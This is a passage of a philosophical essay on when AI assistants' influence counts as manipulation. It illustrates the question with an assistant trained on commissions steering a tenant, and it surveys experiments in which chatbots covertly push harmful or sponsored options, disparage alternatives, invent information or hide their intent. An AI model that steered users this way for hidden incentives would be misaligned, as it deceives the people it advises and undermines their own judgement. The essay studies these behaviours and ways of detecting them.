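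MacLean's more interactive process might mean discussing with Ruth why her answer changes with the order of the questions. Slovic suggests that doctors and patients could weigh alternative reasons and develop a rationale for the decision, which might also protect the patient from regret. He thinks quite different rationales can be equally legitimate if people arrive at them thoughtfully. Ruth could therefore choose either flat without making a mistake. But an assistant could just as easily help her write an excellent rationale for the flat that pays the commission, so it should help her make the case for both flats before she decides.

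Daily use of an assistant creates a further difficulty that a single medical consultation usually doesn't. By the time Ruth looks for a flat, the assistant may have spent a year influencing how she thinks about work, leisure and what good advice sounds like. Those are the standards she would use to judge its influence on her choice. Reviewing the conversation about flats wouldn't reveal this. She would need to compare her views with something that hadn't come through the assistant, such as the view of a friend who has known her for years or a list of priorities she wrote before she began using it. The list could show her what has changed and give her a chance to object, though it isn't truer than her present views. An assistant that made her doubt her own judgement so that she would rely on it more would take away that chance.

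An assistant should not get the same latitude as a friend to influence people, even though many people will come to think of a daily adviser as a friend. Friends tease each other, sulk, and talk each other into holidays without any of these precautions. But Ruth can talk her friends into things too, and they are not having similar conversations with a million other people on behalf of a company. An assistant can sound like a friend without that balance of power.

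The precautions also have drawbacks. In later work, Buss points out that people sometimes express what they care about most deeply by acting on a whim, without examining their motives. If Ruth asked where to have dinner and the assistant went through every restaurant in two orders and questioned her reasons, she would find it exhausting and be no more autonomous. That much effort makes sense for a lease, which is hard to undo. For dinner, the developer can instead check whether a year of suggestions has favoured the restaurants that pay for bookings.

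## The process of influence as a standard

An assistant could hurry Ruth into signing by telling her that three other people have applied for the large flat. If nobody has applied, the claim is false whichever flat she prefers, and even if she hasn't made up her mind. So we can object to fake scarcity without knowing what she truly wants. A *process-based account* of manipulation tries to do the same in harder cases. It defines manipulation by how an influence works or why someone selected it, regardless of the result, so it rejects premise 1.

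Slovic draws a similar lesson from the research on constructed preferences. When professionals help people whose right choice isn't apparent, he writes, "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." He wants that process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. The breakfast script fails this standard because it isn't transparent, but an honest adviser who tossed a coin to pick her opening question would also fail it, because her choice would be arbitrary. Slovic is describing good help, and help can be poor without being manipulative. A definition of manipulation has to specify which faults make an influence manipulative.

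Philosophers disagree about which faults those are. The breakfast script is a hard case for comparing their answers because the assistant says nothing false, and Ruth, who likes both flats, ends up content with the one that pays the company a commission.

### Trickery

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if she dwells too much on something less relevant to her choice. Fake scarcity fails this standard in two ways, since it gives Ruth a false belief and makes her anxious about a shortage that doesn't exist.

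The breakfast script could count as trickery only because it makes Ruth think about the balcony more than she otherwise would. To show that she thinks about it too much, we would have to know how much a balcony should count against eighty extra minutes of travel a day. Economists who tried to purify preferences were looking for weights like these, and we can't derive them from Ruth's own values. The trickery account therefore depends on something very like a true preference.

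It also matters whose ideals we use. In Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to put someone in a state that he himself regards as faulty. By that standard, a letting agent who thinks the journey matters most and works to keep Ruth's mind off it is manipulating her. But the company may have no opinion about how tenants should weigh balconies against trains and may only have noticed what sells. If so, it isn't trying to make anyone fall short of an ideal it accepts. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, which brings back the problem of the missing weights.

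Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that falling short in this way must usually be against the person's interests, or probably be against them in the case at hand. Whether an influence counts as manipulation then depends partly on its outcome, because somebody has to judge which outcomes are good for the person. If the two flats are equally good for Ruth, the script doesn't seem to harm her. A defender could reply that letting a seller's commission guide one's choices is usually against one's interests, even if it does no harm in this case.

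In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) rejects the appeal to self-interest altogether. Klenk thinks a nudge that stops someone from booking a transatlantic flight can be manipulation even if it serves that person's own aim of living carbon-neutrally.

### Pressure

Trickery accounts have trouble with nagging, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and charm offensives, which need not involve a trick. *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (Klenk, 2022) repeats an example of Barnhill's. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so her guilt is appropriate by his own ideals.

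One response is to treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it because he feels intimidated. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

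In his 2025 book, Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure gets the person to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. Moti Gorin gives an example that fits this account well. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without concealing what he is trying to do. After a stressful day she gives in and loses the promotion.

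The mistake account fits cases of pressure less well when the person has no better judgement to act against. Suppose the assistant brings up the large flat thirty times, until Ruth is tired and agrees to take it. If she thought the small flat was better, she has made a mistake. If she was undecided, she hasn't gone against any judgement about the flats, though the reminders were just as tiring. Even someone who preferred the small flat might sensibly accept a slightly worse one to end the reminders.

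With the breakfast script, Ruth's one clear mistake is believing that the assistant is only trying to help her. On this account, the script is objectionable if it works because of that mistake. It would be hard to say the script works this way if tenants who knew about the commission followed the assistant's lead just as often.

Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book gives up on finding a common element. Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, meaning that cases belong to it because they resemble clear examples, with no single feature that all of them must share. The metaphor that holds the cluster together is operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make the metaphor more apt:

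- The influencer intends to operate the person in this way.
- The influencer gets inside the person's head.
- The influence exploits a psychological vulnerability.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects the person doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

The breakfast script has most of these features. The company found a way to sway undecided tenants and uses it covertly, in a conversation that tenants take for advice. Only the fifth feature refers to what Ruth wants, and a case can count as manipulation without it, so Cohen's account doesn't need a true preference. But the concept has no sharp boundary, so two testers could agree on every fact about the script and still disagree about whether it resembles the clear examples closely enough.

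### Tracking and revealing reasons

Other accounts concern how an influence relates to a person's reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the person's rationality intact. The company used sales figures to pick its opening question, and would have asked a tenant afraid of heights the same question if the figures had supported it. On Gorin's account the script is manipulative, although it happens to remind Ruth of a reason she really has.

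Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is more demanding. On his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. But Ruth has good reason to take either flat, and enjoying her Sundays is a good reason to choose one. She falls short only if her reasons favoured the small flat all along. If those reasons depend on what she most wants, the account requires a true preference. If they depend on what is good for her regardless of what she wants, someone else has to rank the flats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers use "reason" in many senses, and that accounts like this are difficult to assess until we know which sense they use.

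Renzo could still object to the script for a different reason. Ruth has reason to discount advice from anyone who profits from her choice, but she can't act on that reason because the company doesn't mention its commission. This objection doesn't depend on how she ranks the flats. But it applies to the silence about the commission, not to the question about breakfast, so it would no longer apply if the company disclosed its commission and kept the script.

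Klenk asks instead what the influencer cares about. In his article on careless influence, Klenk says that someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk's example is an app that reminds people to meditate. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users good reasons to meditate, but the same reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness, and now calls his account the indifference view. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he dropped the earlier word because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan very carefully.

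The breakfast script meets both conditions, and we can say so without attributing any ranking to Ruth. The drawback is that many other kinds of influence meet them too. Few shopkeepers choose their window displays to help customers understand their own reasons, and parents often use whatever works to get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts that much ordinary commerce is manipulative on his view. He treats manipulation as a morally neutral concept and leaves the question of when it is wrong to a separate theory.

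Klenk's account may also cover too little. He counts Mike as a manipulator, but Mike could well be trying to show Janice a reason to stay at home, which is how frightened her parents will be. Similarly, a company might train its assistant to use only true and relevant reasons for taking the large flat. This company cares very much whether its method reveals reasons for doing what it wants, and the second condition doesn't require it to care about the reasons for taking the small flat.

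### Two honest presentations

A careful company could therefore avoid every falsehood, give Ruth only good reasons, and still steer her. Suppose the assistant can describe the flats in either of these ways:

- *Balcony first:* The large flat has a second bedroom and a balcony where you could have breakfast on Sundays. It is fifty minutes from your office by train, which gives you time to read. The small flat is ten minutes' walk from the office, with no balcony and one bedroom.
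- *Journey first:* The small flat is ten minutes' walk from your office. The large one is fifty minutes away by train, which adds about 300 hours of travelling a year. The small flat has one bedroom and no balcony, while the large one has a second bedroom and a balcony.

The 300 hours assume 225 working days, with 40 extra minutes each way:

225 × 80 minutes = 18,000 minutes = 300 hours

Both descriptions give the same basic facts, and Ruth could work out the 300 hours from either. The remarks about reading and yearly hours are both true and relevant. But if query theory is right, the first description may bring to mind more of the large flat's advantages, and the second more of the small flat's. Suppose she would take the large flat after the first description and the small flat after the second.

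A rule against falsehood doesn't cover this case. We could extend it to true statements that imply something false. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on manipulation, give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about recent crashes, which are real but suggest that flying is more dangerous than it is. But the extended rule could still fail to cover the descriptions of the flats, because neither needs to suggest anything false.

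A rule against leaving things out doesn't help either. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a kind of manipulation that uses only sound arguments. In Breakey's example, Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion, and she deliberately doesn't mention some facts about fetal development that she thinks would wrongly put him off. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, provided Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. Breakey thinks it wrongs Bob even if Anna's conclusion is correct, because she is managing what he knows instead of letting him judge for himself.

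By this standard, an assistant would be manipulating Ruth if it never mentioned the train, or if it put the journey time in small print so that she would miss it. But Breakey explicitly exempts emphasis, because people have limited time and he thinks it is legitimate to put one's strongest points first. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for an AI assistant, but both descriptions contain all the facts, so more time wouldn't make either more honest.

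Neither description seems manipulative if the assistant chose between them by tossing a coin, but a description does seem manipulative if the company chose it because of the commission. The words are the same in both cases, so any difference has to lie in why Ruth heard them.

### If the other flat paid the commission

One test is whether the influencer would have presented things the same way if it had wanted the other result. To apply this to Ruth, we keep her and the two flats the same but move the commission to the small flat. If the assistant would then have mentioned the journey first, the commission explains why she heard about the balcony first. Choosing the order by coin toss passes the test, because moving the commission doesn't affect the coin.

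The test doesn't require anyone to know which flat Ruth preferred. It is also stricter than Klenk's condition about revealing reasons. A company that mentions only real advantages of whichever flat pays it a commission can meet that condition, but it fails this test because it switches to the other flat's advantages when the commission does. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. That test addresses a different concern, since a company could tell Ruth everything about its commission and still fail this one by choosing each sentence according to which flat pays.

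Good advisers also select what to say, and the test allows them to base that choice on Ruth's circumstances and on what she has said she cares about. If she has mentioned that she gets sick on trains, a sensible adviser starts with the journey, and he would do so whichever flat made him money.

A more troubling problem is that an adviser may rightly favour one option. Suppose a friend who knows Ruth well thinks the long journey from the large flat will make her miserable, and describes the flats with that in mind. He would have described them differently if he had wanted her to take the large flat, so he fails the test as stated, as does almost anyone who argues sincerely for a conclusion.

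We can repair the test by changing only what the adviser stands to gain. The friend gains nothing from Ruth's choice, and if he is honest, he would give the same advice even if someone offered him a commission on the large flat. He would change it if he learned something relevant about Ruth, such as that she loves trains. A doctor who recommends an operation also passes if she would still recommend it with a different fee.

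The repaired test still lets too much through. An assistant whose developers sincerely believe that everyone should live near work could steer all undecided tenants towards short journeys. The test would miss this because nobody profits, so there is no commission to move. Breakey's discussion of expectations helps explain what is wrong. People know that politicians and salespeople argue for one side, and can seek other views. But someone whose best friend sells cars may expect frank advice from him, even about a car he is selling. If Ruth thinks the assistant is helping her explore both flats while it is really arguing for one, she can't allow for its one-sidedness. The assistant can remedy this by saying that it is recommending the small flat, and why.

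Expectations also limit where the test applies. The request "Please take the flat near me" depends entirely on the result the speaker wants, but nobody would call it manipulative for that reason. The test makes sense only for influence that someone offers as help with deciding, or lets the other person take that way. It therefore identifies one kind of manipulation rather than defining manipulation in general.

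A tester also has to change the right incentive. If a company earned the same fee on either flat, but only if Ruth signed this week, it could pass every comparison between the flats while rushing her into a decision. To detect this, the tester would need to pay the company if Ruth waits, and check whether the assistant still mentions how quickly flats go.

Finally, an adviser with a stake in the outcome may happen to say what an honest one would have said. Suppose Ruth has told the assistant that her Sundays matter more than anything else. An honest adviser would begin with the balcony, and so does the company's assistant, though only because the company makes money from the large flat. Ruth has lost nothing, but only by luck. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Klenk considers a similar case in his chapter on injustice, imagining that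 she really has been, and thinks Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it.

### Incentives and intent in AI

Asking what an influencer wanted is straightforward when it is a letting agent. It is less clear what the question means for an AI system, especially if it developed its habits in training and nobody told it to use them. Carroll and colleagues organise the problem around four features, or axes, that definitions of manipulation use:

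- *Incentives:* whether influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent:* whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness:* how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm:* whether the influence leaves people worse off.

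To find incentives, researchers can draw a *causal influence diagram*. It contains the system's decisions, the facts about the world that those decisions affect, and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. For an assistant that developers train to earn commissions, part of the diagram would be:

opening question → what Ruth wants → which flat she takes → commission

A system has an incentive to control something if its decision can affect its reward by changing that thing. Here the assistant can affect its reward by changing what Ruth wants, so it has an incentive to do so. If the developers rewarded the assistant only for adding up the rent and bills correctly, changing her preferences would not affect its reward. The assistant might still affect her preferences, but it would have no incentive to.

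Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses posts according to a user's current state and receives a reward after each one. If the system maximises total reward over time, a post can also raise later rewards by making the user easier to please or more predictable. A system rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to prepare the user for later ones. But training can reward influence even over a short time horizon, as it does for assistants that learn from people's ratings. A confident tone can make a rater trust an answer and score it highly even when it is wrong.

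The diagram can show developers where to look for manipulation, but it can't identify manipulation by itself. A system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it, because it may lack the data or the ability to discover what works. A language model can also manipulate people without an incentive, by copying manipulative behaviour from novels and other human writing. Some incentives to influence people are welcome. A tutoring system that chooses mathematics exercises, for example, is useful only if it changes what students believe. Drawing the diagram also takes judgement, because it isn't obvious where Ruth's beliefs end and her preferences begin.

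Penalising a system for shifting preferences, or scoring its actions as if preferences hadn't shifted, may not cover what the company does between versions. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning may favour strategies that raise profits, even if no single system plans that far ahead. A company that kept whichever version of its assistant earned the most could arrive at the breakfast question this way.

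Intent is meant to separate such patterns from accidents. A system still trying things out might ask about breakfast once at random, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. Under one definition, by Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The commission-trained assistant had other questions to ask, and it benefits in the sense that it receives a reward. It is harder to establish whether it foresees what Ruth will do, because its model of the world may be hard to find in its internal workings.

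Zachary Kenton and colleagues take another approach, roughly defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose tenants began to take the small flat after the question about breakfast. If the assistant, given the chance to learn, then dropped the question, it had been using it for its effect. This complements the test of moving the commission, which changes what the system gains but not the effect of each question.

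Covertness and harm are no easier to measure. People may be wrong about how a system influences them, and asking whether it did can prompt them to say yes. Even its designers may not understand its strategy. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They regard influence that people know about and accept as persuasion, and influence that people know about but don't accept as coercion. Nagging fits none of these categories, because Ruth may notice and resent it but still be free to refuse. Harm depends on contested judgements about what is good for people, and the script may do Ruth hardly any harm.

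### Manipulation without a manipulator

Now suppose that training on commissions taught the assistant to ask about breakfast, and nobody at the company has noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views about whether a system without human-like intent can manipulate people:

- *Intent is unnecessary*, so the assistant manipulates Ruth.
- *Intent is necessary*, so it doesn't.
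- *Full manipulation needs intent*, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense or exert an influence that resembles manipulation.
- *Indifference is enough*, so the assistant manipulates Ruth if the way it works shows no concern for revealing her reasons.
- *The designer's carelessness is enough*, so the assistant is manipulative if the company didn't take sufficient care to prevent this.

A strict requirement of intent is hard to defend even when the manipulator is a person. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how, even if they are unaware of this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them without consciously intending to. Small children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated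 plans.

A standard that ignored intent would count accidents as manipulation, such as a random question that happens to sway someone. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a middle course, focusing on non-accidental influence. The breakfast question is non-accidental in the sense that the assistant asks it because training rewarded its effect on earlier tenants. This can be true even if the assistant has no plan and the company doesn't know of one.

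The indifference view also applies to this case, but Klenk once had a reason to apply it to nearly all machines. In his article on careless influence, first published in 2021, he suggested that most AI systems could not aim to reveal reasons because they didn't even understand causes. That argument is much weaker now that assistants explain causes and reasons fluently. It is more useful to ask why an assistant gives the reasons it does. An assistant that has learned to mention good reasons only when they bring in commissions can explain them well and still be indifferent to whether Ruth sees them.

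A designer's carelessness seems more useful for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether Ruth was manipulated. Blaming careless designers does direct attention to people who can fix the problem. But suppose two companies sell assistants with the same habit, and only one ran thorough tests, which failed to detect it. If carelessness is what makes an assistant manipulative, then only one of the assistants is manipulative, even though both treat Ruth the same way.

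In a chapter on injustice, Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the influencer's capacities. On this view, Othello would be no less manipulated if Iago turned out to be a robot. The injustice has to be essential to how the person came to act. Klenk borrows David Enoch's example of a hostage who is held in a cellar with only a piano and comes to love playing it. An injustice led to her passion, but she might have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without any injustice, so Klenk doesn't count it as manipulated.

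Applying this to Ruth requires saying what the assistant owed her. Plausibly, it owed her advice that didn't depend on who paid for it. If she took the large flat only because the commission shaped the advice, an injustice explains her choice, even if both flats suited her equally well. This answer relies on a theory of what advisers owe people instead of a true preference, but such theories are also controversial.

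Developers can test whether the reward shaped the advice, whatever we call the result. They could train two copies of the assistant, each rewarded for a different flat, and compare how the copies describe the flats to the same undecided tenants. A systematic difference would be evidence that the commission shaped the descriptions, but it wouldn't show whether either copy intends anything.

The comparison is harder to design if the reward is the user's approval. Neither flat then has a higher reward attached, and the assistant may learn to argue for whichever one Ruth already seems to prefer. To detect this, the developers would need a copy of the assistant trained on a different reward, such as how satisfied tenants are after a year in the flat. But tenants tend to grow attached to what they have chosen, so that copy might learn to recommend whichever flat is easiest to grow attached to.

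## Experiments on AI persuasion judged by each standard

Recent experiments on AI persuasion are useful test cases for the standards because researchers know things about each conversation that Ruth could not know about hers. They know what instructions the AI system had, how often people changed their minds compared with a control group, and sometimes what people thought after learning the truth.

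Premise 1 sets only a necessary condition for manipulation, so it can only be used to rule manipulation out. Nudge ethics requires that an influence benefit people by their own judgement, be easy to avoid and be publicly defensible. The tests for autonomy here are whether the influence was hidden and whether people would reject it if they knew how it worked. The tests for process are whether the influence misled people and whether the advice would have changed if the adviser had stood to gain from a different choice.

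### A best option fixed in advance

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Some made financial decisions, such as which product to buy, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Participants rated each scenario's four options before and after the conversation.

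One of the three agents was neutral and tried to help. The second was manipulative, with a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. The third also had a hidden aim, along with a set of established manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the emotional scenarios, people who talked to the manipulative agent switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, against 12.8% with the neutral agent. For the financial scenarios, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% against 35.8%, but its results section gives 61.4% against 28.3%. The gap is large in both sets of figures, but if the groups were otherwise alike, around half of the harmful financial switches in the manipulative agent's group would have happened without any manipulation.

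Sabour and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives, often by exploiting people's biases and emotional vulnerabilities for personal gain. Although this definition concerns the process of influence, they measure its outcome. They decided beforehand that one option in each scenario was best and the other three were harmful, then counted how many people moved towards each. An agent that covertly steered people to the best option would fit their definition of manipulation but would look like a good adviser in their results.

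How much this matters depends on the option. One of the harmful financial options was a product that didn't exist. Nobody who understood that would pay for it, so the researchers can safely assume a true preference against it. The other two were an excessive product and one that would make the buyer dependent on it, and people can reasonably disagree about what is excessive. In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister might prefer to vent first, even after thinking about it calmly, though psychologists may have good grounds for that ranking.

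Using the participants' first ratings as the baseline instead would also have counted against the neutral agent, since people switched to the best option in 31.7% of the financial cases after talking to it.

Premise 1 therefore can't be used to clear the agent that sold non-existent products, and it gives no clear answer about the one that encouraged venting. Both agents fail the other standards. No company could defend the hidden aim in public, and most participants never mentioned noticing it. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants found the manipulative agent helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about one.

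The agent with the psychological strategies is useful for comparing process-based accounts. It tried to make people feel good far more often than it made them feel guilty, and it changed the subject, invented information and created urgency more often in financial scenarios than in emotional ones. It led people to harmful options in 59.6% of financial cases and 41.5% of emotional ones, about as often as the agent that had only a hidden aim. More people noticed it, with 28.9% mentioning an ulterior motive in the financial scenarios. A test of whether the advice depends on a hidden stake would catch both agents, whereas a ban on a list of tactics would be aimed at the more noticeable one.

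### Books nobody had ranked

The scenarios in that experiment had right answers, at least in the researchers' view. Ruth's choice has no right answer, and neither did the choice studied in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Most chose by talking to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five best matches, and the software picked one of them at random to be "sponsored". A sponsored book was therefore, on average, no better or worse for the reader than the other four.

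The table shows how many participants in each of the five groups chose a sponsored book, how well they could identify the promoted books afterwards, and how their willingness to keep the book changed when the researchers explained the experiment. If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have chosen a sponsored book.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
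|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

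The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

Putting the sponsored book first had little effect compared with changing how the chatbot talked about the books. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books in superlatives almost every time and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. It also added caveats to the other books or described them so flatly that readers had little reason to be interested. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. Salvi and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But it fits query theory, because a reader who hears few reasons to choose the other four books has few to weigh against the sponsored one.

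Salvi and colleagues freely call this influence manipulation, because the chatbot redirected people towards a randomly chosen product and most of them didn't notice. To make that judgment, they didn't need to decide which book was best for anyone.

Under Premise 1, most of what the chatbots did was not manipulation. A reader who asks for a thriller and gets five plausible ones has probably never ranked them, so the chatbot can't have led her away from a ranking she already had. The exceptions are the outright falsehoods that the chatbots occasionally told about sponsored books, since readers presumably preferred an accurate description.

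The chatbot also does well when judged by participants' later preferences. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. This seems too strong, because only between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. Roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. A simpler explanation is that few people in any group cared much which book they had, as expected if they had constructed the preference minutes earlier.

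After participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, they could choose again between the book and the dollar. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. This is close to a direct test of Christman's historical account of autonomy, and most of those who had kept the book still wanted it once they knew how they had come to choose it. However, the explanation they received presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have encouraged them to reject their choice.

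The standards disagree most about the condition with labels. Participants were warned at the start and could see which books were sponsored, so the influence was no longer hidden in the ordinary sense. The labels reduced the chatbot's effect by 5.7 points, which was not a statistically significant drop. So the method can work even when people know about the sponsorship, which means it doesn't meet Strudler's condition for manipulation. But people who know that a book is sponsored may not know that the chatbot is disparaging the other books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's arguments. More specific warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief teaching about AI gives people some protection against political persuasion by AI.

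Nudge ethics also gives an uncertain answer about the labels. Shoppers can easily pick another book, and they seem no worse off by their own judgement. A company could publicly defend having its assistant promote some books, but it would have more trouble defending what the assistant did, which was to discourage shoppers from buying books that nobody had paid the company to promote.

The process standard does not have this difficulty, because the experiment already includes the test of moving the commission. The software sponsored books at random, so the same book was sponsored for some readers and not for others, and any systematic difference in its descriptions must come from the sponsorship. The researchers found almost no difference in wording with the neutral chatbot. The persuading chatbots fail the test, because their wording showed a large difference whether or not there was a label.

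By this test, even the neutral chatbot may count as manipulative, because the sponsorship affected the order of the books, though not the chatbot's wording. The verdict depends on what shoppers expect. People who use a search engine are used to paid results at the top, but people who ask an assistant for a recommendation may take the first book to be its best suggestion.

### Weak when hidden, strong when open

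One of the largest experiments on hidden influence suggests that it can have very little effect, though many definitions treat it as the dangerous kind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

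Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot may have had few chances to persuade, because it could argue only when economic policy came up, and people may seldom discuss that with an assistant they use for recipes and emails. Its weak effect therefore doesn't show that secrecy itself makes influence weak.

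The experiment with books allows a fairer comparison, since every chatbot had a full conversation about the same kind of choice. Here too, hiding the intent reduced the share of sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot that hid its intent tailored its praise to the reader less often and described the other books more fully. These and other changes in tactics accounted for more than half of the drop. Some of the most effective techniques are apparently hard to use unnoticed. Still, the concealed version produced about twice as many sponsored choices as chance would, and hardly anyone could identify the promoted books.

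The standards conflict in the political experiment. One natural baseline is people's earlier views. Both AIs argued against those views, and the open one moved people much further from them. The other is what people would have thought without the persuasion, which we can estimate from the conversations with the ordinary chatbot. The open conversation also took people much further from that baseline. Premise 1 doesn't count against either AI, but if we should worry about distance from a baseline, the open conversation is more worrying.

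The autonomy and process standards lead to the opposite conclusion. People in the open conversation knew that an AI wanted to change their minds, so they could allow for it or argue back. The covert chatbot took advantage of people who thought they were getting ordinary help, and it was instructed to oppose whatever they already believed. The open AI was just as one-sided, but it didn't present its arguments as impartial help. Nudge ethics leads to the same conclusion, because people can walk away from an attempt to persuade them only if they know it is happening.

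Perhaps a covert attempt that shifts opinion by one point has hardly manipulated anyone. In ordinary speech, "she manipulated him" usually implies that it worked, whereas "she was being manipulative" doesn't. The process standard applies to the attempt, so the result is the same whether opinion moves by one point or by twenty. That is reasonable for deciding what an assistant may do, but it doesn't show which failures matter most.

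Velez and colleagues conclude from their result that experiments assigning people to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power of AI in experiments has not led to persuasion in the world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

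This reassurance doesn't apply well to Ruth. Voters rarely ask a chatbot to talk them out of their opinions, but people looking for a flat or a book go to an assistant because they want a recommendation.

### When the persuader has more facts

AI can now outdo expert humans at open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Tadepalli puts the lead over debaters and canvassers at about five points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times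 as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These researchers measured persuasion without trying to sort it into manipulative and legitimate kinds. Simon (2026) offers one way to do so in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describing persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. On this view, how strongly something persuades people doesn't determine whether it is manipulative, since a very good argument, such as a mathematical proof, should be very persuasive.

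Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from quickly producing more information. When they limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees this as good news about human reasonableness because it means that facts persuade people.

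This is good news only if the facts are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments on political issues, compared different instructions for persuading people. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. But when GPT-4o had to concentrate on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling, its accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Newer models may be more accurate, but the result shows that an AI can sound better informed while becoming less reliable.

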